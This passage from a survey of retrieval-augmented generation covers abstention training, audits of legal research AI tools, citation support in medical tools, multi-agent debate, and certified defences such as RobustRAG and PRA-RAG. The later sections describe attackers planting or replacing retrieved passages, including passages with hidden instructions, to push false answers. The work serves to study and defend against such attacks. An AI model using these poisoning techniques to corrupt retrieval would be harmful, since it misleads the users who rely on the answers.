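Joren and colleagues also tried to train the models themselves to abstain. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 2,000 examples from each dataset, after changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples with insufficient context. Both models abstained less often after training. On MuSiQue, Llama's abstentions fell from 53.6% to 38.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 36.2%. Mistral's wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

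The training data may have been part of the problem. About 1,120 of the 2,000 HotpotQA examples probably had insufficient context, and around 720 of those would still have trained the model to answer. Joren and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the most correct answers, which favours answering over abstaining.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, use more elaborate training. They first sample several answers from a model without documents to find out whether it knows the answer. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages contain it. This gives four groups of questions, each with its own preferred response:

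| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model knows the answer | Give the answer | Give the answer from memory |
| Model does not know the answer | Give the answer from the passages | Say "I don't know" |

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to a rejected one. When the answer is in neither the model's parameters nor the passages, even the correct answer can be the rejected response, to discourage lucky guesses. But when the answer is in the parameters and the passages lack it, ERA trains the model to give it unsupported. A model that had already learned the 5 mg dose would be expected to give it even if the search returned a leaflet about another drug.

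ERA also gives some training examples more weight. Two extra output layers estimate which of the four groups a question belongs to. One layer uses the question and the passages, while the other uses only the question. Each divides a total of 1 between the belief that the passages contain the answer ($b$), the belief that they lack it ($d$), and uncertainty ($u$). The uncertainty is 4 divided by 4 plus the total evidence the layer has found, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Conflict between the layers is

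$$\kappa = b_{\text{question}}\, d_{\text{passages}} + d_{\text{question}}\, b_{\text{passages}}$$

and the example's weight is $1 + \gamma\,\kappa\,(1 - u_{\text{passages}})$, where $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect.

Suppose the question-only layer gives $b = 0.1$ and $d = 0.6$, while the layer with the passages gives $b = 0.7$, $d = 0.1$ and $u = 0.2$. The conflict is 0.01 + 0.42 = 0.43. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 1.34, so the example counts about a third more than usual. If the layer with the passages were much less certain, the weight would stay close to 1.

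$\kappa$ measures disagreement between layers about whether the passages contain an answer, and one of those layers is given only the question. Shin and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as a conflict between the model's memory and the retrieved evidence, but it does not compare the remembered answer with the one in the passages. If the model remembered 10 mg and the passages gave 5 mg, both layers could still agree that the passages contained the answer, and $\kappa$ would be low. Removing the question-only layer made abstention considerably worse, so that layer seems to help even if their interpretation of $\kappa$ is doubtful.

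The main comparison was with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that also sorts questions by what the model knows and what the passages contain. The tests used three sets of factual questions. The published rates imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | DTA | 31 | 45 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | ERA | 45 | 39 | 16 |
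| Llama 3.1 8B | DTA | 35 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ERA | 38 | 18 | 44 |

ERA gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones with both models, but its effect on abstention differed between them. When neither source had the answer, Llama abstained 75.9% of the time with ERA and 59.6% with DTA, while Qwen abstained 40.8% of the time with ERA and 47.6% with DTA. About half of Llama's abstentions with ERA were on questions it should have been able to answer.

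Shin and colleagues also tested Qwen on questions about events from 2010 to 2025, some paired with passages they had altered to be wrong. ERA's F1 score for answers was about twice DTA's, mainly because DTA abstained too readily on unfamiliar material. Both Qwen and Llama are small models, so these results don't show how well the largest models of 2026 recognise when the context is insufficient.

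### Searching again

A system that detects insufficient context can also search again, as FAIR-RAG does. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers. For example, it can find a server's ID in a project's documents and then use it to look up the server's specifications in another database. Searching again can let a system give a supported answer instead of abstaining, if the information exists and the system does not wrongly classify the context it already has as sufficient.

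## Legal research tools and research agents under audit

Most of the tests described so far used systems that researchers could set up themselves. Customers of a commercial product have to rely on the vendor's claims or on an audit by outsiders. In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, began selling tools that search their databases and write answers with citations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval had reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's main tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research.

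Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the tools' answers. The peer-reviewed version (2025) has the same main figures.

### The questions and the grading

Magesh and colleagues tested the tools on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not choose them by how the tools performed, although they had already tried one of the tools. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from practice papers for the bar exam. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. For example, one asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight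 that would have fallen on solar panels.

The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's own guides and articles. For comparison, they gave the questions to GPT-4 without any documents. They instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

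People with legal training graded the answers by hand. One false statement made an answer incorrect, even if it was unimportant. If an answer was correct, the graders also checked its citations. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. These are the grades for four possible answers:

| Answer | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
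| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucinated |

Refusals and irrelevant answers also counted as incomplete.

This standard is stricter than requiring support, because the cited source must also be valid law for the place and time in question. If a model copied the 10 mg dose of zolpidem from the 2012 leaflet, its answer would be supported, but these graders would call it a hallucination. They did not run a causal test, so a grade of "accurate" does not show that the tool used the source it cited.

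To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 41 of them (85.4%). That is good agreement for such complex answers, but it means some of the grades are debatable.

### What retrieval gained

The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
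| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points for the 17% figures and six or seven for the 33%.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' own summary, calls the reduction in errors substantial. It also mentions their earlier study, in which general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions, though that study used a different set of questions.

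However, two of the tools improved on GPT-4 largely by answering fewer questions. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, those from Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 had similar rates by this measure, which would put GPT-4 near 46%. Ask Practical Law AI gave only about 75 direct answers, so the comparison could have missed a moderate improvement. Westlaw's result is more surprising because its tool appears to run on GPT-4 and could search a large database of cases and statutes.

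An incomplete answer is safer than a false one that ends up in a court filing, but a research tool that doesn't fully answer most questions is not much help.

Answer length may explain part of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Because a single false statement fails an answer, Westlaw's longer answers had more chances to fail. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, the share of its direct answers containing a hallucination would rise from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

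The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, and they also hallucinated often on general questions like those in the bar exam, so the trick questions do not explain the high hallucination rates either.

### Tracing the errors

One graded answer concerned *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a case about the online world Second Life. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered that the court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created. The tool had found the case and cited a relevant passage, but the passage described an announcement by Linden, the defendant, that it would recognise those rights. The error arose after retrieval, when the tool treated the company's announcement as the court's view.

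Other errors began earlier. Lexis+ AI made a search error when asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. In another answer, it chose the wrong authority, describing a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as current law while citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned that rule.

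Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. An answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

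These are shares of each tool's hallucinations, so they exaggerate how much more search failures affect Lexis+ AI than Westlaw. Search failures contributed to hallucinations on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. Better search alone would therefore do little to close the gap between them. These figures are approximate because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received.

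Westlaw's tool also sometimes based a statement on an overruled case without citing it, which made the error harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and withheld any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the citations left the statements that most needed checking without a source.

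### The vendors' replies

The first version of the audit, published in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI because the company had refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. A critic quoted in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the researchers should have used the company's actual legal research tool. Thomson Reuters made the same complaint in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), arguing that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes and would understandably do badly at it. LexisNexis welcomed the comparison and published its own account, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which pointed out that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law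 AI.

The complaint was reasonable, although Thomson Reuters had advertised its guides as a way for lawyers to find accurate answers across all major practice areas. The company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. The results for the intended product therefore still did not support the claim that hallucinations were close to zero.

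Thomson Reuters then disputed the audit's questions. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company's internal tests had found about 90% accuracy, based on how its customers used the tool. This does not necessarily contradict the audit's 42%, because customers may ask easier questions and the audit did not count correct answers without citations as accurate. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions, which suited their aim of checking whether retrieval had solved the problem, and that they did not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary work. They also note that the vendors had published no benchmark results. Outsiders cannot compare the 90% with the audit's figure without the questions and grading rules behind it.

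The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis limited its promise to linked citations, which can be true as long as every link leads to a real document. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which somebody else wrote the opinion. The answer would pass a test of whether the case exists, but not one of whether the source supports the claim. The second test is more useful to a lawyer, who can easily discover an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to find out that it was misdescribed.

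Emily Colbert, a senior vice president at Thomson Reuters, wrote in *AI on Trial* that lawyers should never use the company's tools in place of thorough research. This is sensible advice, but checking every statement and citation takes time, which reduces the tool's benefit. Magesh and colleagues still think such tools can be a valuable starting point for research.

### Real references and supported claims in medicine

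The audit covers products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so the rates may not apply to current products. But the distinction between a real source and a supported claim also matters for newer tools.

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool that searches the medical literature to answer clinical questions. They checked all 4,979 references in its answers and confirmed none as fabricated. Most were recent and came from high-impact sources. This is strong evidence that OpenEvidence rarely invents references. However, they did not check whether the references supported the clinical claims, so the answers could still contain errors like the one about *Bragg*.

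*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) directly tested whether cited sources supported the sentences that cited them, but in a research system instead of a commercial product. The system retrieved abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and gave them to four language models, which answered 500 questions from BioASQ with citations in the text. An entailment model then checked each cited abstract against the sentence that cited it. When the models received three or five abstracts, only 27–41% of the citations had support, and the share fell further with more abstracts.

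The entailment model may have been too strict and rejected citations that a doctor would accept, for example when the abstract supported the claim in very different words. But even if it missed a quarter of the supported citations and made no other mistakes, only 36–55% of all citations would be supported.

Ma and colleagues also gave the models the documents that BioASQ lists as relevant, which removed most of the uncertainty about the search. The answers improved, but the citations did not support them much better. This suggests that the models often cited badly even when they had good sources, much as Westlaw's tool often misread cases that its search had found. The result does not show how often OpenEvidence's references support its claims, because OpenEvidence may choose and check its citations differently.

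### How repeated search can spread an early error

Checking each citation separately may also miss an error that affected the search itself. Some newer systems, often called research agents, search many times and use what they find to decide what to look for next. Mishra and colleagues describe such a system as having a working memory, $M_t$, which holds the question and everything the system has gathered by step $t$. When the model draws a conclusion $c_t$, the system adds it to the memory:

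$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{c_t\}$$

The model uses this memory to choose its next action and to write the final answer. In this basic form, a false conclusion stays in memory alongside the retrieved documents and can influence every later search.

An error from the legal audit shows how this could happen. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered that a bankruptcy rule makes certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late claim. The rule contains no such statement. The claim seems to come from a 1996 decision that is probably no longer valid, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional.

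Westlaw's error appeared in a single answer, but a research agent could make the same mistake at the start of a long report. It might then search for cases where courts dismissed late claims because the deadline was jurisdictional. That search would favour decisions from before 2004. The agent could quote them accurately, and each citation would support the sentence beside it, but the report's advice would be wrong. A neutral search for whether the deadline is jurisdictional would be more likely to find the 2004 ruling.

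The risk grows with the number of steps if nothing corrects the errors. For illustration, if each step independently had a 5% chance of adding a false statement, a ten-step search would have about a 40% chance of adding at least one. Further searching can also correct an error, as it would here if the agent found the 2004 ruling and revised its conclusion. Repeated search could therefore make a report more or less accurate, depending on how often the agent notices such conflicts.

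Mishra and colleagues list compounding hallucinations among the severe risks of these systems. They argue from how the systems work and do not establish how often an early error reaches the final answer. In one of Yoran and colleagues' chains, a poor early answer led to a search for "Mary", which took the chain to the mother of Jesus, but their error counts do not show how often early answers misdirected later searches in this way.

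Measuring directly whether continued searching tends to spread errors in an agent's memory or remove them would require an intervention. Researchers could insert a false statement into the memory after the agent's first search, run the remaining steps and compare the report with one from an unaltered run. They could then count how many later queries repeated the statement and how many reports kept it.

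## Answering from each document separately, then combining the answers

A false statement in a retrieved document can lead to a wrong answer even when a system searches only once. An ordinary RAG model reads all its documents together, so one bad document can affect how it uses the good ones. Some systems instead have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers. MADAM-RAG does this to resolve disagreements between documents, and RobustRAG does it to limit the harm from documents that an attacker has altered or planted.

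Reading one document at a time also narrows down where an answer came from, although the model may still have used parametric memory.

### Documents that disagree

Documents can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the year Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for a machine learning researcher with the same name. A third wrongly gives 1998 for the player, and a fourth describes his early career without a birth year. A good answer includes 1963 and 1956 but not 1998.

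Wang and colleagues' dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 questions that mix these problems. The questions come from AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset about different people and things that share a name. Each question has one to three right answers, and one to three documents support each answer. They found these documents by web search and cut them into passages of up to 100 words. They then added up to two documents with misinformation and up to two that were irrelevant or of low quality, which they call noise. To create misinformation, they replaced the right answer in a real document with a plausible wrong one.

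On average, a question comes with 3.84 documents that support a right answer, 0.61 with misinformation and 1.08 with noise. An average of 0.61 means that at least 39% of the questions have no misinformation, so the main difficulty for many questions is finding every right answer. An answer counts only if it includes all the right answers and none of the false ones, so a system that answered only 1963 would get no credit.

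### How the debate works

MADAM-RAG assigns each document to a separate agent. The agents are copies of one language model with different documents in their inputs. In the first round, the agent for document $d_i$ reads only that document and the question $q$, and writes an answer with an explanation:

$$r_i^{(1)} = L(q, d_i)$$

An aggregator, also a language model, reads all the agents' responses and writes a combined answer $y$ and an explanation $e$. In each later round $t$, every agent reads its document again together with the aggregator's latest summary, and can keep or change its answer:

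$$r_i^{(t)} = L(q, d_i, y^{(t-1)}, e^{(t-1)})$$

The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. The system returns the aggregator's last answer. With five or six documents, three rounds take about 20 calls to the model, compared with one for ordinary RAG.

In the Jordan example, the agents that answered 1963 and 1956 can both keep their answers once the aggregator has explained that the answers are about different people. The agent that answered 1998 has a document about the same player as the 1963 agent's document, so those two answers conflict and the aggregator should reject 1998.

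The aggregator's prompt includes a worked answer to this example, which shows how useful evidence can get lost. Two of the four documents contain career dates that rule out 1998, since the player entered the NBA in 1984. The agent with the first document reports only the birth date. The agent with the fourth mentions the 1984 date, but the worked answer treats that agent's response as useless. The worked answer rejects 1998 because the first agent answered 1963, but gives no reason to trust the first agent over the third. A model that follows this example could settle such conflicts from parametric memory.

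### What separate reading and debate added

Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with ordinary RAG, the model's memory alone, and Astute RAG. Astute RAG has the model write down what it remembers, sorts this and the retrieved documents into groups that agree, and picks the most reliable answers. The tests used questions from RAMDocs, AmbigDocs, and a part of FaithEval in which the documents contradict each other but only one answer is right. The scores are percentages of fully correct answers.

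| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary RAG | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No documents | 26.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Ordinary RAG | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
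| Qwen2.5 72B | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | No documents | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary RAG | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did best in every comparison, but its lead on RAMDocs was small. Out of 500 questions, it answered nine more correctly than ordinary RAG with Llama, which could easily be chance, and 29 more with Qwen. GPT-4o mini must have been tested on a smaller sample, because 2.5% of 500 is not a whole number. The gains on FaithEval were larger. GPT-4o mini did worse there with the contradictory documents than with no documents, but reading the documents separately raised its score above the no-document level.

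Wang and colleagues also tested the aggregator and the debate separately, using Llama on FaithEval. Without an aggregator, the system joined the agents' answers into a list, and three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 21.1 points over one round. With an aggregator, the extra rounds added only 5.3 points. After three rounds, adding the aggregator raised accuracy by 19 points, though the strict scoring probably exaggerates its value. When documents contradict each other, a joined list will usually contain a wrong answer and get no credit, so almost any way of choosing between the answers would help.

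Ordinary RAG scored 27.3%, and MADAM-RAG scored 43.1%. Subtracting the 5.3 points that came from debate leaves 37.8% for a single round with an aggregator. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers once. On RAMDocs, the share of MADAM-RAG's answers that were right rose only from 67.4% after one round to 68.6% after three.

Separate reading works only if each agent can find the answer in its own document. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) adapted the method to questions on which Chinese and English documents disagree. The system extracts a candidate answer from each document, and software groups matching candidates. It returns the answer if there is one group, lists the conflicting answers if there are several, and abstains if there are none. With Qwen2.5-7B, the system was right on 96.7% of 300 questions, compared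 with 89.0% for a single prompt containing all the documents sorted by language.

However, these documents introduced their answers with fixed phrases such as "the answer is", and a simple pattern-matching program scored 100%. When Kang and colleagues removed the phrases and retested 100 questions, their system's accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 68% for the single prompt. The system scored 100% when given the right candidate for each document, so the extraction step caused the failures. It did produce fewer candidates that no document supported (5% against 30%). These results come from one small model and artificial documents, and a larger model would probably extract answers more reliably.

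### When false documents outnumber true ones

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of supporting documents in 200 questions with two right answers, giving one answer a single document and the other between one and three. Ordinary RAG's score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score fell less, since one agent always starts from the single document.

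In another 200 questions, two right answers had one document each, and the researchers added one to three documents that promoted a false answer. The scores of ordinary RAG and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest. When three documents support the false answer and only one supports each right answer, counting documents would favour the false one. An agent may also detect nothing wrong with its document, because the text is real except for the replaced answer. To reject the false answer, the system has to detect a conflicting detail or rely on the model's memory, and the experiment does not show which it did.

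Debate can also spread a false belief. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested three-agent debates with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on 114 questions from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. Giving one agent a false fact lowered accuracy by 15.8 points, to 71.9%, and giving it to all three lowered accuracy by 32.5 points, to 55.3%. Giving one agent a true and relevant passage made no significant difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

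The information that agents share affects how well they resist such errors. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of shared memory for debating agents. When sources disagreed, one returned a single winning fact and the other returned all the conflicting facts in ranked order. Returning all the conflicting facts raised F1 by 0.34 and cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items. MADAM-RAG's agents receive only the aggregator's summary of the previous round, which may be a weakness because the other agents might never learn of a right answer that the summary leaves out.

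### Limiting what a planted passage can do

A real attacker might design false documents to defeat a particular system, for example by getting a malicious web page into the top search results. Wang and colleagues did not design theirs this way. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence, and can write anything in a limited number of passages. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage alone, then combines the answers in one of two ways, both of which limit the influence of any one passage.

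One way is to count keywords. A plain vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, so software extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer. It counts each keyword only once per answer and ignores answers of "I don't know". A keyword survives if its count is at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer. For short questions, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3, so ten answers give a threshold of 2. If one planted passage makes the model answer "Mount Fuji", the word "Fuji" has a count of 1 and does not survive, however often the passage repeats it. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages again. The protection is weaker when few passages are useful. With five answers the threshold is 1, and a single planted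 passage can get its keyword through.

The other way is to combine the model's predictions one token at a time. The model predicts the next token separately for each passage, and the system adds up the probabilities. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the token with the highest total is far enough ahead of the second, the system writes that token. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any documents. This method keeps more detail in long answers than combining keywords does, but requires access to the model's probabilities at every step.

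### What the guarantee covers

A multiple-choice vote is the easiest case to work through. Suppose that there are ten passages and an attacker can replace any two of them. The leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$. The attacker does the most damage by replacing two passages that support the leader with two that support the runner-up. The leader then has $a - 2$ votes and the runner-up has $b + 2$, so the leader is certain to win only if

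$$a - 2 > b + 2, \quad \text{or} \quad a - b > 4$$

| Original vote | Worst result after two replacements | Safe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 2, with one "I don't know" | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 7 to 3 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 6 to 3, with one "I don't know" | 4 to 5 | No |

Planting new passages gives the attacker less power than replacing existing ones, because the attacker cannot choose which passages to remove. New passages push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. If the attacker plants two, the original top eight remain, and an answer is safe if it leads by more than two votes among them.

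Xiang and colleagues use similar reasoning for keywords. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the attacker can plant one passage. A keyword always survives if it appears in at least two untouched answers and never survives if it appears in none, so the attacker can only affect whether keywords that appear in exactly one survive. They therefore run the model with every combination of those keywords and certify the question if the answer is right every time. If there are more than 15 such keywords, they treat the question as uncertified because there are too many combinations to check.

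The test used 100 RealtimeQA questions about recent news. The model, Mistral-7B, answered only 8% of them correctly without documents. Each question came with ten passages, and the attacker could plant or replace one.

| System | Right without an attack | Certified, one planted | Certified, one replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 69% | None | None |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 71% | 38% | 28% |
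| RobustRAG, token by token | 62% | 37% | 23% |

The 38% means that for 38 of the 100 questions, nothing the attacker could write in one planted passage would make the answer wrong. RobustRAG can also resist attacks on questions without this guarantee. In tests of two known types of attack, which used false text or hidden instructions, the keyword version answered 72% correctly, while ordinary RAG answered 16% and 5%. But an attacker might find a more effective attack than those tested, so only the 38% is guaranteed.

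A user cannot tell from the guarantee whether a particular answer is safe, because the check needs the untouched passages and the correct answer, and a system in ordinary use has neither. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later defence that uses RobustRAG as a baseline, describes the guarantee as proof that the system always returns accurate responses, which overlooks the 62 questions with no guarantee. Protection also shrinks as the attacker controls more passages, and it disappears when half are malicious.

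RobustRAG took about 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG on short RealtimeQA questions. The model reads each of the ten passages separately, but each reading is much shorter than a reading of all ten together.

### A faster successor with a different guarantee

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, aim to avoid the computation of repeated answers by choosing among the passages before the model answers. Their system usually retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by its embeddings and considers the distance from that group within which more than half of all the groups lie. It looks for the group where this distance is smallest. It then averages the embeddings of that group's passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and the model answers from this average.

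The method relies on most groups containing no poisoned passage. If one of the eight passages is poisoned, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean, which is less than half. Tan and colleagues describe 20% of the passages in their main tests as poisoned, but they round this down to one passage in eight.

The table compares the two systems under an attack that plants false text. It gives the percentage of right answers, followed by the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

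| Model | Dataset | RobustRAG: right / attacks succeeded | PRA-RAG: right / attacks succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 66 / 9 | 62 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B | MS-MARCO | 66 / 12 | 63 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 56 / 24 | 37 / 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | Natural Questions | 40 / 8 | 49 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B | MS-MARCO | 40 / 7 | 68 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B | HotpotQA | 31 / 10 | 49 / 0 |

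PRA-RAG reduced successful attacks in all six comparisons. It gave more right answers with Vicuna but fewer with Mistral. With Mistral on HotpotQA, it prevented attacks on about 21% of questions, but its accuracy was 19 points lower, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the attacker's chosen answer rather than finding the right one.

Tan and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per answer for PRA-RAG and 26 to 27 seconds for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.7 seconds for RobustRAG's keyword version with the same model on short questions. The datasets differed, but such a large gap between the RobustRAG times suggests that much of PRA-RAG's speed advantage comes from how Tan and colleagues ran RobustRAG.

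PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker in that it limits only how far an attack can move the combined embedding, whereas RobustRAG certifies that an answer will stay right. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure, so the limit allows a large change in meaning.

Tan and colleagues can show that the system picks a clean group only if they also assume that clean and poisoned groups are separate in the embedding space. That may hold for text written to push a false story, but a small edit could be harder to detect. A copy of the updated zolpidem label with 5 mg changed to 10 mg might have almost the same embedding as the original. PRA-RAG did better than RobustRAG at blocking the attacks in these tests, but it does not offer a stronger guarantee of correctness.

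### Counting sources or debating them

Counting how many passages support each answer does not distinguish a correct minority answer from a false one. Suppose ten passages give a birth year for Michael Jordan. Eight give 1963 for the player, one gives 1956 for the researcher, and one planted by an attacker gives 1998. With a threshold of 2, RobustRAG would keep 1963 and drop the other two years. MADAM-RAG could keep 1956, because the agent assigned to that passage can explain that it is about a different person.

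A majority answer can also be wrong even when it is safe from tampering. If seven old zolpidem leaflets give 10 mg and two updated labels give 5 mg, the outdated 10 mg wins the vote, even if an attacker replaces two of the documents. The documents may not be independent either. Seven websites that copied one old leaflet would count as seven sources.

Debate can recover a minority answer only by giving up the isolation that RobustRAG's guarantee depends on. After the first round, every agent reads a summary based on all the documents, so one planted passage could influence all the agents. The aggregator also reads responses to the planted passage directly, and nothing limits how much weight it gives them. The agents are also copies of the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues showed that debate improved average accuracy when documents were randomly altered, but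 they did not test it against an attacker trying to exploit the debate.

A system could also consider how trustworthy each document is. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses search rank or other reliability signals to select documents, and offers its own proof of robustness. Xiang and colleagues ignore ranks and dates because an attacker may be able to manipulate them. That caution makes sense for the open web, but in a hospital's own collection, where staff control the documents, publication dates would be a better guide to the current dose of zolpidem than the number of leaflets that repeat the old dose.

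Debate is a reasonable choice when questions are ambiguous and planted documents are unlikely. Counting is safer when outsiders can add documents, provided several independent sources are likely to contain the answer.

### Answers that need several documents

Answering from each document separately can prevent a system from answering when no single document is sufficient. For the earlier question about the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*, one passage may name Xawery Żuławski as the director, while another names Małgorzata Braunek as his mother but does not mention the film. A model given both passages can connect them, but a model given only one should reply "I don't know", even though the retrieved passages together contain the answer.

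RobustRAG can reduce this problem by putting several passages in each group. When Xiang and colleagues used groups of three, the token-by-token version recovered the seven points of accuracy it had lost on RealtimeQA, but it could certify fewer answers. Grouping helps with the film question only if both passages are in the same group. With ten passages in random order and groups of up to three, the chance of that is 20%. Even then, the correct answer could get only one vote, and a planted passage in another group could give a wrong answer the same number.

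The evidence on how much isolation hurts is mixed. In Tan and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG scored 57% on HotpotQA with Mistral and 44% with Vicuna, while ordinary RAG scored 55% with both. HotpotQA is an imperfect test because models can answer some of its questions from one passage or from memory.

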